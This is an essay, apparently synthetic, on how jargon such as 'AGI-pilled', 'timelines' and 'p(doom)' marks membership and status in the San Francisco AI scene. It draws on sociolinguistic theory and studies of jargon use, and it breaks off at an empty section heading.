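# "AGI-pilled", "p(doom)" and "cope": jargon as a marker of membership and status in the San Francisco AI scene

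## The San Francisco AI scene and where its words come from

People who build, fund and worry about advanced artificial intelligence in and around San Francisco share a specialised vocabulary. They ask one another for their "timelines", meaning their estimates of when AI will match human beings at most mental work, and for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Someone who is "AGI-pilled" has become convinced that human-level AI is coming, usually soon. "Cope" is a belief that, in the speaker's opinion, someone holds for comfort. Some observers think that these words also show who belongs to the scene and make certain opinions embarrassing to voice there.

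The scene centres on San Francisco because OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of AI models, are based there. By late 2026 it was hard to live in the city without noticing the scene. Oreskovic (2026), in *Robot cage fights and snorting nanoparticles*, describes driverless cars weaving around cyclists, billboards urging employers to "stop hiring humans" and a café whose drinks are named after tech companies. Redford (2026), in *The great vibes divergence*, writes that Oakland, across the bay, felt the two previous tech booms about as strongly as San Francisco did but has missed this one. Some of the people who did most to shape how the scene talks, however, live in Berkeley, next door to Oakland.

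### Who talks, and where

The most influential speakers are the staff of the AI companies. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who interviews them off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that very few people have the skill to build the most advanced models, so their private beliefs strongly influence decisions that affect everyone else.

Startup founders and investors are a looser crowd with their own jargon. In *Please Scan Me*, the essayist Moller recounts a party in a Russian Hill mansion in the autumn of 2025 where the guests said "agentic" and "workflow" and described every product as a "layer". One man called his software, which replaced call-centre workers, "the conversational layer", and a woman called her therapy app "the emotional support layer". Moller writes comic memoir and may have embellished the dialogue, but the essay is a reminder that much of what people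 say at an AI party in San Francisco is ordinary sales talk, unrelated to when machines will match human beings. Larger questions also came up in a party game, in which the host asked everyone to write on a sticky note whether AI could make people immortal.

Rationalists and effective altruists have been part of the scene longest. The rationalists, a community devoted to reasoning better, gathered around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught author who co-founded an institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of AI and then concluded that AI would probably kill everyone. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded effective altruism, which studies how to do the most good. In *Among the AI Doomsayers*, a New Yorker report on these circles, Marantz (2024) describes how the two movements increasingly overlapped as AI risk became a leading concern of both. Their opponents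 are the "effective accelerationists", or e/acc, who expect AI to end disease and make interstellar travel possible, provided that people worried about its risks do not hold it back.

These groups mix socially. Some of the people most afraid of AI work at the companies that build it, while others campaign for those companies to close. In 2022 the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, whom Marantz quotes, compared this to a world where oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. That contact helps explain how people who disagree about nearly everything else can share a vocabulary.

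Many of the parties are small. Marantz attended a dinner in West Berkeley at the home of Katja Grace, lead researcher at a nonprofit that studies the future of AI. The guests, who included a former OpenAI researcher and the head of a forecasting institute, argued on the sofa until midnight. Marantz reports that "What are your timelines?" is a normal way to open a conversation at such gatherings. Grace had earlier lived in a series of group houses, where a dozen or so people might share rent, chores and philosophy papers. One was called "the Bailey", after the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a person makes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged. Visitors who didn't know the term needed the joke explained. Across the bay, the area around Hayes Valley got the half-ironic nickname Cerebral Valley from its "hacker houses" full of AI founders.

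The same people also meet in larger groups at conferences. Between meetings, they post long arguments on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and short ones on X, where company researchers, investors and anonymous jokers reply to one another.

### AGI and timelines

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term in the early 2000s to set their ambition apart from "narrow" programs that could only do one thing, such as play backgammon. People don't agree on a more precise definition, and Sun collected rival ones in an essay on jasmi.news, *agi (disambiguation)*. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, finds the term too religious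 and prefers "powerful AI". OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed in a contract that AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems capable of earning $100 billion in profit. The critics Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, see this variety as a sign that people define the term to suit their own finances or mystique.

The disagreement over AGI continued after industry leaders said it had arrived. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal announcement, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that the word had become marketing. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026)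 objects that neither man gave a definition or a test. The model's abilities were not in doubt. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests systems in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. But two people can accept both figures and still disagree about whether AGI is here, because they define the word differently. A person who says that AGI is far off may be predicting how machines will develop, or may only be using a stricter definition.

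A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI, or some similar milestone, will arrive. Timelines are "short" if the date is near and "long" if it is distant, so "she has short timelines" means she expects AGI soon. People say their timelines have shortened when they expect AGI earlier than they did before.

People in the scene plan their lives around when they expect AGI. Somebody who expects it in three years has little reason to spend six on a degree, and good reason to join a company or a safety group at once. A writer in The Point's *Dispatches from the present* describes a friend who estimated a roughly ten per cent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade, and left medical training for research on AI and pandemics in Berkeley. Marantz reports that some residents of the rationalist houses gave away their savings because they assumed that within a few years money would be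 useless or everyone would be dead. Others draw the opposite conclusion about money. Sun lists among the motives of AI researchers a wish to secure their own future before automation creates a "permanent underclass", people with no way back up once machines do the paid work. When she asked researchers what an ordinary seventeen-year-old should do to prepare, almost all had no idea.

Companies have also had a financial stake in when AGI arrives. The AI Now Institute's *AI Generated Business* (2024) describes how OpenAI, in its early years, offered investors the pursuit of AGI in place of a business model. Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early. Brockman said in September 2026 that the term "AGI" no longer triggers anything in the contract. Individuals still have a stake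 in the date, which gives people an innocent reason to ask a stranger about timelines, because the answer explains a good deal about how that person has decided to live.

### Three sources of the vocabulary

The habit of putting numbers on beliefs comes from the rationalist forums. Globaia, in a guide to futurist movements, dates LessWrong to 2009 and describes a community that trained its members in probability theory and in spotting their own biases. Their model was Bayes' rule, a formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose a woman gives AGI by 2030 a probability of 20 per cent, or odds of one to four. A research result then appears that is twice as likely if AGI will come by 2030 as if it will not. Her odds double to two to four, and her probability rises to about 33 per cent. Rationalists call the starting figure a "prior" and the change an "update", and people now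 use both words without calculating anything. Sun, while explaining that she was not yet a believer, wrote that she had "updated in the direction that yes, AI really matters". "Timelines" and "p(doom)" are part of the same vocabulary. The forums also had close ties to the companies. According to Arc, Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky speak, and Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, their first major investor. Sun traces the whole public language of AI, including timelines and risk scenarios, to "50 people in a hyper-niche subculture". The number is rhetorical, but she seems right that the language spread from a small group to the public.

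Some of the scene's rougher slang comes from video games and imageboards, which are anonymous forums such as 4chan. The ending "-pilled" comes from the red pill in the film *The Matrix*, which men on some forums used to describe their own political awakenings. "Cope" was a common taunt on imageboards. An "NPC", or non-player character, is a video game character controlled by the computer. Gamers call a brilliant player "cracked", and sf-isms, an online glossary with 90 entries of San Francisco tech slang, now applies the word to an exceptionally fast startup engineer. The glossary also lists "clanker", an insult for robots that began in *Star Wars*, and "Claude-pilled", for a person who has reorganized their working life around Anthropic's coding tool. It is mostly guesswork who brought each word into AI circles, because imageboard users post without names and their threads soon disappear,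 but the words most likely came through X. Their half-joking tone came with them, so a speaker can claim to be joking if somebody takes offence.

The third source is the companies' slogans, of which "Feel the AGI" is the best known. It was the refrain of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist. Outsiders learned of it in November 2023, when the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" in The Atlantic, days after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press. Hao and Warzel reported that Sutskever led the staff in chanting the phrase at the company's 2022 holiday party. Later accounts differ on the setting. Hanna and Bender place the chants "around the office", while the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, in a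 2025 article that Mind Matters quotes, puts them at team meetings and presents the story as hearsay. The party is the best-supported date for the chant, though Sutskever may well have used the words earlier.

"Feel the AGI" is a call for conviction and makes no claim that can be checked, unlike the forum vocabulary of timelines, which can turn out to be wrong, and probabilities, whose basis can be questioned. The slogan has since spread well beyond OpenAI. sf-isms defines it as an exclamation for the moment when a model does something that changes what the speaker expects of the future, and calls it "part chant, part diagnosis, part recruiting pitch". The same crisis produced a companion phrase, "what did Ilya see?", which the investor Marc Andreessen asked on X after Sutskever had taken part in the board's action against Altman and then regretted it. Andreessen had ridiculed people who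 fear AI, as Fortune (2023) noted, but the question suited them too, since it hinted at a frightening secret in the laboratory. Sun names both phrases as mantras of the believers.

### Two claims about the words

One claim about this vocabulary is that people's use of it shows whether they belong to the scene and how high they rank in it. Sun says something similar about the central term, which she thinks makes more sense as "faith, field-building, and ingroup signaling" than as a technical milestone. Members of the scene certainly think about rank. The glossary has an entry for "anti-signal", a trait or credential that lowers a person's standing in San Francisco tech. It is harder to establish whether words such as "p(doom)" raise or lower anyone's standing, and a word can identify insiders without affecting their standing.

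The other claim is that the vocabulary makes people lose more standing for saying that AGI is far off. Taking AGI seriously once carried a similar risk. According to Fortune (2025), Altman recalled that pursuing AGI was "cancelable" in OpenAI's early days and that it was hard to overstate how far from the mainstream the idea was in 2014. Founders like to remember having been outsiders, but Marantz also reports that speculation about AGI was marginal for years, even in the Bay Area, until ChatGPT came out. So opinion in the scene can reverse within a decade. Much of that reversal is obviously due to AI becoming far more capable, and a forecaster whose predictions keep failing will lose standing whatever vocabulary people use. For the claim to hold, the words themselves must add to the loss of standing that the evidence about AI would cause anyway.

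## How a word comes to mark membership or rank

To most linguists, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Insiders use 'jargon' to confuse the rest of us*, jargon is the specialised vocabulary of a trade or group. Physicists need "leptons" and typographers need "sans serif". Outside linguistics, the word is usually a complaint. Shan-Estelle Brown, in *Talking the Talk*, quotes two definitions from Russel Hirst, who teaches technical communication. One is the language of a trade, and the other is the pretentious, excluding or evasive use of such language. The neutral sense is more useful for studying a group because it leaves open whether a particular word shuts anyone out.

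Jargon and slang both belong to particular groups, but slang is informal. EBSCO makes this distinction and illustrates jargon with terms that insurance companies routinely use in their newsletters, such as "third-party claims" and "limited liability". By that standard, "timelines" is jargon, while "cope" and "AGI-pilled" are slang, although people use "AGI-pilled" for a serious belief.

A shibboleth is a word or usage that insiders can be recognized by because outsiders don't use it correctly. The name comes from the Book of Judges, in which the men of Gilead held the crossings of the Jordan and made each traveller say "shibboleth". Their enemies from Ephraim could only say "sibboleth", and the Gileadites killed them. The word's meaning didn't matter, since any other word that Ephraimites mispronounced would have worked as well.

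Most signs of membership only shift the odds that someone belongs. In *IYKYK*, a study of extremist forums, de Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2025) asked expert annotators whether seeing somebody use a word in a neutral setting would make them think it more likely that the person belonged. The same question works for any group, and Bayes' rule shows how to calculate the answer. Suppose, using invented figures, that one customer in ten at a San Francisco café works in AI, which is odds of one to nine, and that people in AI are thirty times as likely as the others to say "timelines" when they mean dates for AGI. If someone at the next table says it, the odds that this person works in AI rise to thirty to nine, a probability of about 77 per cent. The word is good evidence of membership but not proof. If outsiders pick it up, the ratio of thirty falls towards one and the evidence weakens.

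A status marker raises or lowers a person's standing among people who already belong to a group. In an army, the uniform shows membership and the stripes on the sleeve show rank. If all members use a word equally often and equally well, it cannot mark rank among them, even if it reliably distinguishes them from outsiders.

### How a word starts to suggest a kind of person

Sociolinguists use the term "indexical meaning" for what a word, or even a vowel, suggests about its speaker. In the early 1960s William Labov studied how people on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, pronounced the vowel in words such as "right". *Three Waves of Variation Study* (Eckert, 2012) reports that islanders had been drifting towards the mainland pronunciation for years, but Labov found some of them going back to the old one. The fishing community led the return as mainland-controlled tourism threatened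 its hold on the local economy. The old vowel, which had once shown only that a speaker came from the island, came to suggest that the speaker was an authentic islander.

The anthropologist Michael Silverstein described this process in general terms in a 2003 article on what he called "indexical order". At first, one group happens to use a form more than others do, and perhaps nobody notices. Later, listeners notice and connect the form with qualities they already attribute to the group. Speakers can then choose the form to claim those qualities, or avoid it because of that association. Listeners may in turn notice the choice and hear somebody trying to seem authentic. This gives the form another layer of meaning, and the cycle can start again.

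The rationalists' verb "update" could have gone through these steps. People thinking about Bayes' rule would have used it first, and listeners would have come to associate it with care about evidence. A founder who has never calculated a probability can now say "I've updated on that" and sound careful, though a colleague who has heard it too often may think the founder is pretending. This sequence is a guess, and confirming it would take dated examples and a record of how listeners reacted.

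A single linguistic form can have several social meanings. In her 2008 article "Variation and the Indexical Field", Penelope Eckert gives the example of a crisply released "t" at the end of a word, which American listeners may hear as educated, prissy or angry depending on who is speaking and how. She calls the whole range of related meanings the indexical field.

Eckert's fieldwork in high schools around Detroit shows why it is risky to assume that such a form directly marks membership of a group. The pupils had two opposed groups, the college-bound "jocks" and the "burnouts", who rejected the school as a place for social life. Burnouts used more urban and non-standard forms, but a small set of girls who prided themselves on being the biggest burnouts used them more than anyone else. If the forms had only meant "burnout", these girls would have had no reason to use them more than other burnouts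 did. Eckert concluded that the forms stood for characteristics and only indirectly for the group. By the same reasoning, somebody who says "AGI-pilled" may mainly be claiming foresight or a taste for radical ideas.

Speakers can also choose not to sound like their group. Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues (2015), in *Computational Sociolinguistics*, give the example of women who choose to sound more like men in some settings. They warn that a pattern that holds on average is a poor guide to how one person will talk. Some AI researchers, for example, surely expect AGI within three years but can't stand the slang.

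Words for wine are closer to the AI vocabulary than vowels are, because they describe something in the world as well as the speaker. In *Semiotic vinification*, Silverstein recalls coining the term "oinoglossia", or wine talk, for the way American English speakers have learned to discuss wine. Somebody who calls a wine subtle and well balanced describes the drink and also comes across as having the palate to notice. Silverstein (2004), in *Cultural concepts and the language culture nexus*, adds that certain privileged settings have the power, often political or economic, to license particular words with particular meanings. In AI, the leading companies are the obvious candidates for such settings. When Ilya Sutskever told OpenAI's staff to "feel the AGI", his record as a scientist gave the phrase an authority it lacks when a consultant repeats it.

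Enregisterment is the anthropologist Asif Agha's term for the process by which the public comes to recognise a scattered set of speech forms as one way of talking. His main example is Received Pronunciation, the British accent of the public schools and the old BBC. Over more than two centuries, pronunciation guides, novels and eventually broadcasts taught people to link the accent with a social type, until far more people could identify it than could speak it. Glossaries and jokes likewise teach people to link certain jargon with San Francisco tech workers. A reader of the sf-isms glossary learns what each expression means and that people in San Francisco tech have a recognisable way of talking.

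### Anti-languages and subcultural capital

Some groups build a vocabulary in opposition to the society around them. The linguist Michael Halliday described the extreme case in "Anti-Languages" (1976), which drew on the speech of Elizabethan vagabonds, Polish prisoners and the Calcutta underworld. Such groups keep the grammar of the ordinary language but replace its words where their activities differ most from everyone else's. They also have many words for their main concerns; in one study Halliday used, Calcutta's criminals had 21 words for "bomb" and 41 for "police". Halliday thought secrecy was only part of the reason, and that talking in an anti-language also helped members maintain an alternative society with its own ranks and rewards.

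The comparison with AI is limited, because people in the scene publish their arguments openly and some of them run companies worth billions of dollars. De Kock (2024), in *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context*, cites Drake for two social uses of in-group language. It hides a group's talk from outsiders, and it shows solidarity by demonstrating that the speaker knows and accepts the group's norms. People who willingly explain a word on podcasts are unlikely to be using it to hide their meaning, so solidarity is the more plausible motive. Halliday's observation about piled-up words may also apply, since the scene has many names for people who disagree with it.

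Sarah Thornton's *Club Cultures* (1995), a study of British dance clubs and raves, is a better fit for a fashionable scene. Thornton adapted the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of cultural capital, the education and taste that give people social advantages. Clubbers had their own version, which Thornton called subcultural capital. It included the right records and haircut and, above all, being in the know. Using current slang helped unless a clubber overdid it, because visibly trying too hard was the quickest way to lose status. If AI slang works the same way, the number of insider words people use will be a poor measure of their standing, and heavy use may even count against a newcomer.

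### Jargon as a convenience

A simpler explanation for most jargon is that people need it. Shan-Estelle Brown cites the view that jargon is essential for naming new things the language has no word for. Jargon also saves time. "What are your timelines?" is shorter than "When do you expect AI to match people across most cognitive work?", and people who ask this several times in an evening will shorten it whether or not they care about status. The Christian Science Monitor treats the resulting division between those who understand a term and those who don't as a by-product.

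People can also pick up a group's words without a motive. *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception* (2016) reviews research that found people in conversation start to choose similar words, both in person and on social media, and that this happens even in fictional dialogue. An engineer who says "timelines" by her second month at an AI company may just be talking the way her colleagues do.

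Empty jargon can look informative, so it is still worth checking whether a term is useful. *Specialist jargon hides trivialities* (Horizons, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw a social media post about why crunching candy can release a spark of light. The post said that crushing "candy plotens" can result in visible light. This explanation was circular, but "plotens", a word the researchers had made up, hid the fault. When participants had to answer follow-up questions or give their own explanations, they realised that they hadn't understood and lowered their ratings. A listener at a party can test a term in a similar way by asking what it means.

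### Four questions to ask of a word

Four questions help to tell a useful term from a marker of membership or rank:

1. Is there a plain synonym?
2. Does the word carry information that the synonym lacks?
3. Do insiders react when somebody misuses it?
4. Does using it change how people treat the speaker?

A word has a good reason to exist if it has no plain synonym, or only one that loses information, even if it also marks membership or rank. If insiders react when someone misuses the word, using it correctly probably helps them recognise one another. To show that it marks rank, researchers have to compare how people treat a speaker when only the word changes.

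"Gradient descent" is the standard procedure for training AI models. A model contains many adjustable numbers, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong its outputs are. The procedure calculates how to change the numbers to make the loss rise fastest, then moves them a small step in the opposite direction. For example, a model might have a single number, *x*, and a loss of (*x* − 3)². At *x* = 0, the slope of the loss is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the new value of *x* is 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6. The next step brings it to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer to 3, where the loss is zero.

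Replacing "gradient descent" with "trial and error" would change the meaning, because making random changes and keeping the good ones is a different method. Insiders correct misuse of the term because it leads to false conclusions. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot normally runs gradient descent while answering a question has misunderstood when training happens. Using the term well may earn a person respect, but mostly because it shows knowledge that colleagues could discover in other ways. It is a weak sign of belonging to the San Francisco scene, because students everywhere learn it in their first machine-learning course.

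"Timelines" does have a plain synonym, "forecast of when AGI will arrive", which loses little. The plural is somewhat useful to a careful forecaster, who may give AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 20 per cent chance of arriving after 2045. The word also implies that AGI will arrive at some point, which a neutral question would leave open. A newcomer who answers "What are your timelines?" by describing a product launch shows that he is new, and will probably get a friendly explanation. Marantz reports that the question is a normal way to open a conversation at Berkeley gatherings, which is good evidence that fluency goes with membership but no evidence that asking the question raises anyone's standing. Other guests may think more highly of a person who gives a well-argued answer, but because of the argument rather than the jargon.

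"AGI-pilled" means "convinced that AGI is coming, usually soon, and will change nearly everything". The slang gives no date or probability, so it is less informative as a forecast than a timeline. Choosing it over the plain version mostly shows that the speaker has a joking manner and knows some internet slang. The ending also makes the word easy to understand. De Kock and colleagues had an expert check candidate words from a forum for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate, and 570 of the 1,401 confirmed in-group terms contained one of seven recurring pieces, including "pill". Anyone who knows the pieces can decode a new compound on first hearing, such as San Francisco's "Claude-pilled". A person who calls a colleague AGI-pilled merely for liking chatbots is misusing the word, which describes a belief about the future, though it is uncertain whether anybody would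 bother to correct the mistake.

Observing conversations can't show whether the word "AGI-pilled" itself changes how people treat the speaker, because people who use it usually also hold the belief it describes. If a company hires a candidate who says "I'm AGI-pilled", the recruiters may have wanted someone who expects AGI soon, and might have hired the same person for saying so in plain English. A fair comparison needs two candidates with identical records and forecasts, only one of whom uses the slang. Adding a third candidate with the same record, who uses the slang fluently but says AGI is decades away, would make the comparison more informative. If recruiters rejected the third candidate and treated the other two alike, they would be responding to the opinion rather than the vocabulary.

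### What researchers have measured in online groups

Most measurements of group language come from online forums, which keep a dated record of who wrote what. None of the studies below examined the San Francisco AI scene, so they can show only how other groups use jargon.

Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and four co-authors (2013) followed the members of two beer-review communities for as long as they were users. They built statistical models of each community's language at successive points in time and measured how much each member's posts differed from the community's language at the time. They used cross-entropy, which is a kind of average surprise. A pair of words adds one bit if the model gives it a probability of one half, and three bits if the probability is one eighth.

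New members took up the community's latest expressions and helped to change its language. According to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a summary of the study, they settled on the terms of their own "generation" about a third of the way through their stay and were then less inclined to adopt newer ones, whether they stayed for one year or ten. De Kock notes in a review of this research that members who didn't adopt new expressions were also more likely to leave. A person's vocabulary can therefore show roughly when they joined. In AI circles, someone who still says "friendly AI", the rationalists' older name for much of what people now call alignment, has probably been around since the early forums. Such a person may rank high despite using dated terms, so new slang isn't a reliable sign of standing.

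Two beer forums may not be typical of online communities. Zhang, Hamilton and colleagues (2017), in *Community Identity and User Engagement in a Multi-Community Landscape*, compared 283 topic-based forums on Reddit, using comments from 2013 and 2014. They scored how specific a word is to a community by taking the natural logarithm of its frequency there divided by its frequency across all the communities. A word that is four times as common on the cooking forum as it is overall scores about 1.4, and a word that is equally common on the forum and overall scores zero. A community's distinctiveness is the average score of the words in its comments. A similar score, which compares each month with the community's whole history, measures how quickly its vocabulary changes.

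Communities with a distinctive vocabulary kept somewhat more of their users from one month to the next, with a correlation of 0.33 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But distinctiveness had almost no correlation (0.03) with the number of months the average user stayed. A fast-changing vocabulary correlated more strongly with both monthly retention (0.70) and length of stay (0.41). A community's size and activity explained 35 per cent of the variation in monthly retention, and adding the two language scores raised that to 60 per cent. Forums about sports teams, for example, always had new games and players to discuss, and they kept their users. The AI scene also has a constant supply of news, and plenty of people may stay for the news and learn the words along the way.

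Zhang and colleagues then compared active members with outsiders, who had commented only once in a community but were active elsewhere on Reddit. In 60 per cent of communities, members' language was closer to the community's own than outsiders' was, and the gap was widest where the language was most distinctive. In 94 per cent, members used more community-specific words than outsiders did. These results are less impressive than they sound, because the word scores cover only nouns. "Risotto" is a distinctive word on the cooking forum because people there cook risotto. The method can't distinguish nouns that members need from nouns they use to show they belong, so it doesn't show whether the words had plain synonyms.

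*Jointly modelling the evolution of social structure and language in online communities* (de Kock, 2024) deals more directly with people's social position. It examines the "manosphere", a group of anti-women communities with a record of real-world violence, and is used here only for its method. De Kock drew on 4.35 million Reddit posts to build a model that combined data on which users took part in the same discussions with data on which words each user favoured, and allowed both to change over time. The model sorted users into their communities more accurately than models that lacked one of these elements, and it better predicted where users would post next. Whom people talk to therefore adds information to what their vocabulary reveals.

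De Kock also reports an earlier finding, made with Hovy, that people in extremist groups who used more of the group's jargon posted much more and had more social connections. This doesn't show that they had higher rank, because a person can take part in hundreds of discussions without being admired. Nor does the correlation show whether the jargon came before the posting and connections, since people who post constantly have more chances to meet others and learn the words.

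These methods still rely on people who know the group to say which words matter. To build a test set of 1,803 words, de Kock and a doctoral student who specialises in the manosphere judged whether each candidate the statistics picked out strongly signalled membership. Their agreement score was 0.726, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Informed judges can evidently agree on most of a group's markers. It would be easy to ask a few dozen people inside the San Francisco scene and a few dozen outside it the same question about "timelines" and "AGI-pilled".

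### Who uses more jargon, and who gets away with it

In experiments, Zachariah Brown, Eric Anicich and Adam Galinsky (2020) found that low status makes people use more jargon. This suggests that the guests who use the most jargon at an AI party may not be the most important. In two of their nine studies, the team examined the titles of 64,000 dissertations and master's theses, and found more complex language and more acronyms in titles from lower-ranked universities. That pattern could have other causes, such as differences in what the universities teach, so the team ran four further studies with 1,500 participants to test whether low status itself increases the use of jargon, and three more, with over 1,100, to find out why.

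*People use jargon to make up for their low standing* (Warren, 2020) describes several of the experiments. In one, business students entered a competition to pitch a start-up and chose between two descriptions of it. One said the company would "obtain a first mover advantage", and the other said it would "become one of the first companies" in its field. Some students were led to feel relatively low in status by believing that their rivals were graduates with their own companies. They chose the jargon 41 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for students who believed that their rivals were undergraduates. The difference is modest, and most students in both groups chose the plain version.

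In another experiment, pairs of participants chatted live online. One played a researcher at a conference and answered the other's questions, using notes that gave each technical term with a plain equivalent, such as "bi-pedal locomotion" and "two legged walking movements". Those cast as staff of a small community college that others in the field looked down on used more of the technical terms than those cast as respected Ivy League researchers. When another group chose between titles for a talk, the low-status participants again favoured jargon, and reported thinking more about how the audience would judge them. Galinsky told Columbia Business School that people use jargon when they feel insecure. Galinsky, Brown and Anicich (2024) later studied the titles of academic conference posters in *Local and Global Status Insecurities Independently Predict Compensatory Jargon Use*. They report that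 a low-ranked institution and a low rank among one's co-authors each predicted more jargon, independently of the other.

High-status people use jargon too. Brown told Tatler Asia that senior staff at a company often use it out of habit, because the words come to mind quickly, while junior staff overuse it when they feel that others are evaluating them. A chief scientist and an intern might therefore say the same sentence, and the jargon alone would not reveal the speaker's rank.

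These findings apply only partly to AI jargon. In the experiments, every piece of jargon had a plain equivalent. "Gradient descent" has none, so a junior researcher who uses many technical terms may simply have a lot to explain. The team also studied complex language, acronyms and legalese rather than half-joking slang such as "AGI-pilled", which people may use differently. The results apply best to words like "timelines", which a speaker can replace with a plain alternative.

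Warren points out that the experiments leave open whether jargon actually persuades listeners that the speaker has high status. Brown told Columbia Business School about other research that partly answers this, in which listeners were more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when a low-status person said them. If that holds in San Francisco, a well-known researcher can say "feel the AGI" and sound perceptive, while a job applicant who says it sounds like an imitator. The phrase would then get its prestige from the speaker, and people with little standing would gain least from using it.

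Watching who copies whose language may be a good way to find out who ranks higher. Ananthasubramaniam, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Linguistic Style Matching in Online Communities*, review evidence that people with less power adapt their language more. Lawyers, for instance, adapt to justices more than justices adapt to them. That research is mostly about style, including small words such as pronouns and articles, but jargon can be compared the same way. At San Francisco's AI parties, founders describe their products as "layers" and researchers ask about "timelines". If founders start saying "timelines" but researchers don't start saying "layers", that would be a fair sign that founders look up to researchers.

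## "AGI-pilled": a word for conversion

In *The Matrix* (1999), a rebel called Morpheus offers the hero, Neo, two pills. Neo can take the blue one, wake up in bed and go on believing whatever he likes, or take the red one and see the world as it is. Morpheus warns him that he can't go back after taking the red pill. Neo takes it and learns that the life he knew was a computer simulation. By the same metaphor, a person who is "AGI-pilled" has taken a pill and can now see that artificial general intelligence is coming.

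### From a film to a suffix

*A new pill for every ill* (Prażmo, 2025) traces how "pill" turned from a noun into a word ending. Men on Reddit and 4chan who believed that feminism had deceived them adopted "the red pill" as the name for their awakening. Prażmo dates this to about 2013 or 2014, but the metaphor must be a little older. Know Your Meme reproduces a comment of 24 November 2011, from a blog with a similar readership, in which a user proposed taking the "black pill" and accepting that no personal effort could fix a systemic problem. That term would have puzzled readers who didn't already know about the red pill.

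"Red pill" began as an ordinary adjective and noun. Then people turned it into a verb, "to redpill someone", and called the convert "redpilled". Once several colours were in use, people started putting other words in front of "pill", including references to animals, body parts and books. "Breadpilled", for example, means won over to anarchism, after Peter Kropotkin's *The Conquest of Bread* (1892), a meaning that is hard to guess from the word's parts. Prażmo collected her examples by hand in 2022 and 2023 from sites where she expected to find them, so they show how varied the coinages are but not how common.

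The suffix "-pilled" lost most of its political meaning as it spread. *So many ways to be -pilled*, an essay on the suffix, defines it as "under the influence of". Its examples include "Baypilled", from a native New Yorker who had spent nine years in the Bay Area, and "George-pilled", from a New York Times article about the land-tax campaigner Henry George. Kaitlyn Tiffany, whom Prażmo quotes, wrote in The Atlantic in 2021 that people were claiming to be pilled on red sauce and on cats sitting in gardens. She thought the word was "approaching the point where it means almost nothing at all".

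Wiktionary defines *-pilled* as "dedication to or a heightened awareness of something". It matters which of these a speaker means by "AGI-pilled", because awareness, unlike dedication, implies that the thing is real.

The origin of "AGI-pilled" is unclear. In a 2025 jasmi.news essay on the meanings of AGI, Jasmine Sun recalls asking friends to introduce her to the "most AGI-pilled person you know". They evidently knew the word, so it was probably already in circulation, most likely on X. By the autumn of 2025, journalists were using it for a wider public. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that many people at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, were "AGI-pilled", and he put the word in quotation marks only the first time. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), published on 30 October, has a section headed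 "How Silicon Valley got AGI-pilled".

### What people mean by it

The word often just means that somebody expects AGI soon. Lee's first example of an AGI-pilled person is Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, which argues that AI will soon reach human level and then rapidly improve itself. Lee joined a role-playing exercise that Kokotajlo ran at The Curve.

Lee also uses the word for people who expect AGI to change nearly everything. He doubts that AI is about to cause the social and economic upheaval that "AGI-pilled folks expect". Most people who hold one of these beliefs also hold the other, so speakers seldom need to separate them, but a person can hold only one. Lee points out that electric motors went on sale in the 1880s but factories didn't widely use them until the 1920s, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam-driven shaft. An engineer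 who knows this history might expect AGI by 2028 and still think companies will need decades to reorganise around it, while her colleague might expect AGI in 2050 and think it will transform the world within a year. It isn't clear whether "AGI-pilled" describes either of them.

Being AGI-pilled doesn't mean looking forward to AGI. Lee applies the word to Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligent AI will kill everyone.

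More loosely, people may call somebody AGI-pilled for using AI heavily. A manager might say it of a sales team that runs every email through a chatbot. This meaning is the least well attested, and "Claude-pilled" already covers much of it, but the word could plausibly shift this way because heavy use is one way people come to the belief. *gateway drug* (2026), a personal blog post, describes that path. The blogger starts with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code, and moves on to ChatGPT. The blogger then learns about scaling laws, the regularities in how models improve as developers add data and computing power, and soon starts listening to Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, on which AI researchers discuss the technology's future at length.

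### "A good proxy for human capital"

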